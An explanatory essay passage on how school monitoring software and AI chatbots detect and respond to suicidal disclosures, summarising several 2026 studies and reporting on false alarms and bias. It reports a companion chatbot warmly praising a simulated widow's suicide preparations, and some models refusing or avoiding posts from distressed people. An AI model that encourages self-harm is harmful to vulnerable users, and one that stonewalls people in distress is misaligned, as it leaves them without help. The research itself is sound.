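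A pupil may use monitoring to ask for help rather than hide from it. A former school superintendent near Seattle described a pupil, possibly a victim of trafficking, who wrote messages knowing that staff would read them through Gaggle.

None of this evidence shows how many suicidal people stop disclosing their thoughts, or whether false alarms contribute more to this than the monitoring itself. Researchers could learn more by anonymously surveying pupils about suicidal thoughts before and after a school announces its monitoring. If the survey found as much distress as before but the number of alerts halved, pupils would probably be hiding it.

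### Disclosures that nobody acts on

A false alarm usually leaves a record because someone has to deal with it, but a missed disclosure often doesn't. If a classifier labels Cara's fifth joke as hyperbole, she sees no banner and no counsellor hears about her. A common error of the model that Qadir and colleagues trained on teenagers' private messages was to label disclosures as hyperbole. Each of those mistakes could also confirm a person's belief that nobody notices.

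Companion chatbots can encourage a user who discloses suicide plans, which is worse than overlooking the disclosure. In a simulated conversation from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), an elderly widow described preparing for suicide to a chatbot playing a friend. The danger was clear without a keyword list, but the chatbot warmly praised her preparations and gave her no crisis resource in 20 turns. This was one of the study's worst cases, so it isn't typical of companion chatbots.

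General-purpose chatbots recognise most crises. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which found the failures that Nix described in TIME, tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the user's part. Clinicians also listed what a good final reply should contain, weighting each item by importance, and three language models graded the replies against these criteria. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20%.

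The study's most widely reported figure is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one action that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues reread 200 of the conversations with a missed action and found that the model had still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. It offered none in the other 5.5%, which works out at about 2% of all fully recognised crises.

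Failing to name a specific service can still matter, because "consider talking to someone" gives a frightened person very little to do. But *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that no clinically grounded test of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict what happens to real users at high risk. Longer replies also scored higher in DistressBench, though someone in a crisis may not want to read 700 words.

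### A correct flag and a poor reply

The audit by Nepal and colleagues shows that a chatbot can recognise the danger and still handle the rest of the conversation badly. In all 2,550 scripted conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. The simulated user then declined up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually repeated it through all ten.

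The Claude models continued to ask about the user's safety in nearly every reply, while Gemini rarely did so once the user had changed the subject. Neither approach is clearly right. Chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In 8,818 replies, chatbots urged users to seek help after the user had refused it, but they asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of those replies. A user who is afraid of the cost, or of losing their job, needs an answer to that fear more than another copy of the helpline number.

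In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. They tested the models without the instructions and safeguards that companies add to their apps, so ordinary users may get different replies.

A model can also refuse to engage. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm from three collections, including 1,504 from r/SuicideWatch. Only two models refused often. Phi-4-mini refused or avoided 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 9% to 19%. GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%, and the others hardly ever refused.

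Inattention was more common. A second model checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress, giving wrong information or agreeing with a harmful belief. Depending on the model, 18% to 64% of replies to the r/SuicideWatch posts had at least one fault, mainly because they failed to attend to what the person had disclosed.

Goel and colleagues then told the models which suicidal themes a classifier had found in each post. This is roughly what happens when a detection system passes its flag to a chatbot. The models refused less, but four of the eight gave significantly more faulty replies to the r/SuicideWatch posts, and none gave significantly fewer:

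| Model | Faulty replies, post alone | Faulty replies, post and classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 57% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 64% |

Some of the added faults were suggestions of irrelevant support services and needless advice to escalate. A flag evidently made the models more likely to act, but it didn't indicate what would help.

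Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. They describe three levels of concern and how the model should acknowledge the disclosure, check immediate safety and help the person find support at each level. The lowest level calls for empathy without needless escalation. With these instructions and no label, the share of faulty replies fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and collections. With both the instructions and the label, it fell in all 24, to between 2% and 7%.

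The improvement may look larger than it is. The same team wrote the instructions and adapted the list of faults, so a model that followed the instructions would do well on the list. Most of the models tested are also small or old. Goel and colleagues did not test jokes separately, so a developer should check that the instructions don't make a chatbot treat Aisha as an emergency. Still, a page of written guidance is easy to add, and any company that passes flags to a chatbot should try it.

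The tone of a refusal also matters. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 16 models' replies to 200 harmful requests and found that most refusals were blunt and moralising. They warn that such replies could shame people in sensitive situations, but they did not measure users' reactions. Models seem gentler with people who are openly distressed, since the median model in DistressBench met 98% of the criteria for not moralising. The risk is probably greater for someone whose only sign of distress is a request for harmful information. A model should refuse to provide it but still talk to the person about why they asked.

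Even a kind reply with the right crisis number may not be enough. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after months of confiding in the chatbot. The chatbot had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to a trained human. A person could have asked her permission to ring the therapist and then made the call.

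### Who bears the errors

Children are monitored far more than adults. Twelve of the 14 school monitoring companies watch pupils around the clock, and pupils who have only a school laptop can't avoid it. DistressBench found that replies to under-18s and adults were almost equal in quality (scores of 0.707 and 0.710), but its criteria hardly tested whether the help was suitable for a child, who may not be able to reach a service without a parent.

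CDT's 2024 survey, summarised by The Pitch, found differences in what students experience after a flag:

| Experience | Group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| In trouble after a flag, or know someone who was | 55% of LGBTQ+ students | 41% of other students |
| In trouble for how they responded to staff about a flag | 33% of students with disability plans | 27% of other students |

These are reports by students, and the first question includes their friends' experiences. The second result suggests that a false alarm can harm a disabled pupil twice, first through the alarm itself and then through a bad reaction to the interview.

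Dialect is another likely source of error. The Pitch cites an American Civil Liberties Union report that found algorithms are worse at interpreting Black dialects and that tools for detecting hate speech and bullying flag Black students' posts too often. A suicide classifier could make similar mistakes with slang that was rare in its training data, but findings about other tools do not prove that it does.

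There is even less evidence about speakers of other languages. DistressBench, the audit by Nepal and colleagues, and most of the chatbot research on crises use English, and DistressBench also assumes American services. A model that performs well in English might miss an idiom in Tagalog or send someone in Manila to a phone number that works only in the United States. Nobody has shown whether suicide classifiers work equally well for people with diagnoses such as autism, psychosis or depression, and the disability figures above concern discipline, not detection.

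Counting flags isn't enough to measure unfairness. If one group of 1,000 pupils has 100 at risk and another group of the same size has 50, a classifier that finds 80% of those at risk and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 125 pupils in the first group and about 88 in the second. The first group would receive about 40% more flags, although the error rates are identical. LGBTQ+ students have higher rates of suicidal thoughts, so some of the extra flags they reportedly receive may be correct. An auditor would need recall and the false alarm rate for each group. RAND researchers wrote in TIME that companies reveal too little about how they generate alerts for outsiders to carry out such an audit.

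### How widely to flag

Supporters of broad flagging argue that saving a life justifies some unnecessary conversations. A school counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, told The Pitch that she was sceptical of monitoring until she received an alert within weeks of starting a trial. She couldn't reach the pupil's parents, so she drove to the house and found clear signs of immediate danger. The software also helped her identify sociable, successful pupils who hid their distress well and might never have worried a teacher watching for changes in behaviour.

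Critics reply that finding pupils at risk is only useful if somebody has time to help them. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost about as much as one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND review, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. A district that already has a waiting list would probably do more good by hiring another counsellor instead.

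The case against wide flagging is that false alarms hurt the people flagged and discourage everyone else from speaking openly. A pupil called out of class over a short story may not show anyone her next one. If she later becomes suicidal, the school may have lost its best chance of finding out.

Supporters can answer that much of this harm comes from how a school responds to an alert, which it can change without turning off the software. A counsellor in Vancouver said even mild alerts let her meet students she didn't know. She could speak privately to the writer of the short story, praise the story, and ask how things are going. Schools could also tell pupils about the monitoring in advance, keep discipline separate from mental health, and call the police only when someone is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach them.

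These changes would make most false alarms bearable, but they would not protect every pupil. A counsellor who believes a child is in danger may have to tell the parents, and some parents will react angrily to what their child wrote.
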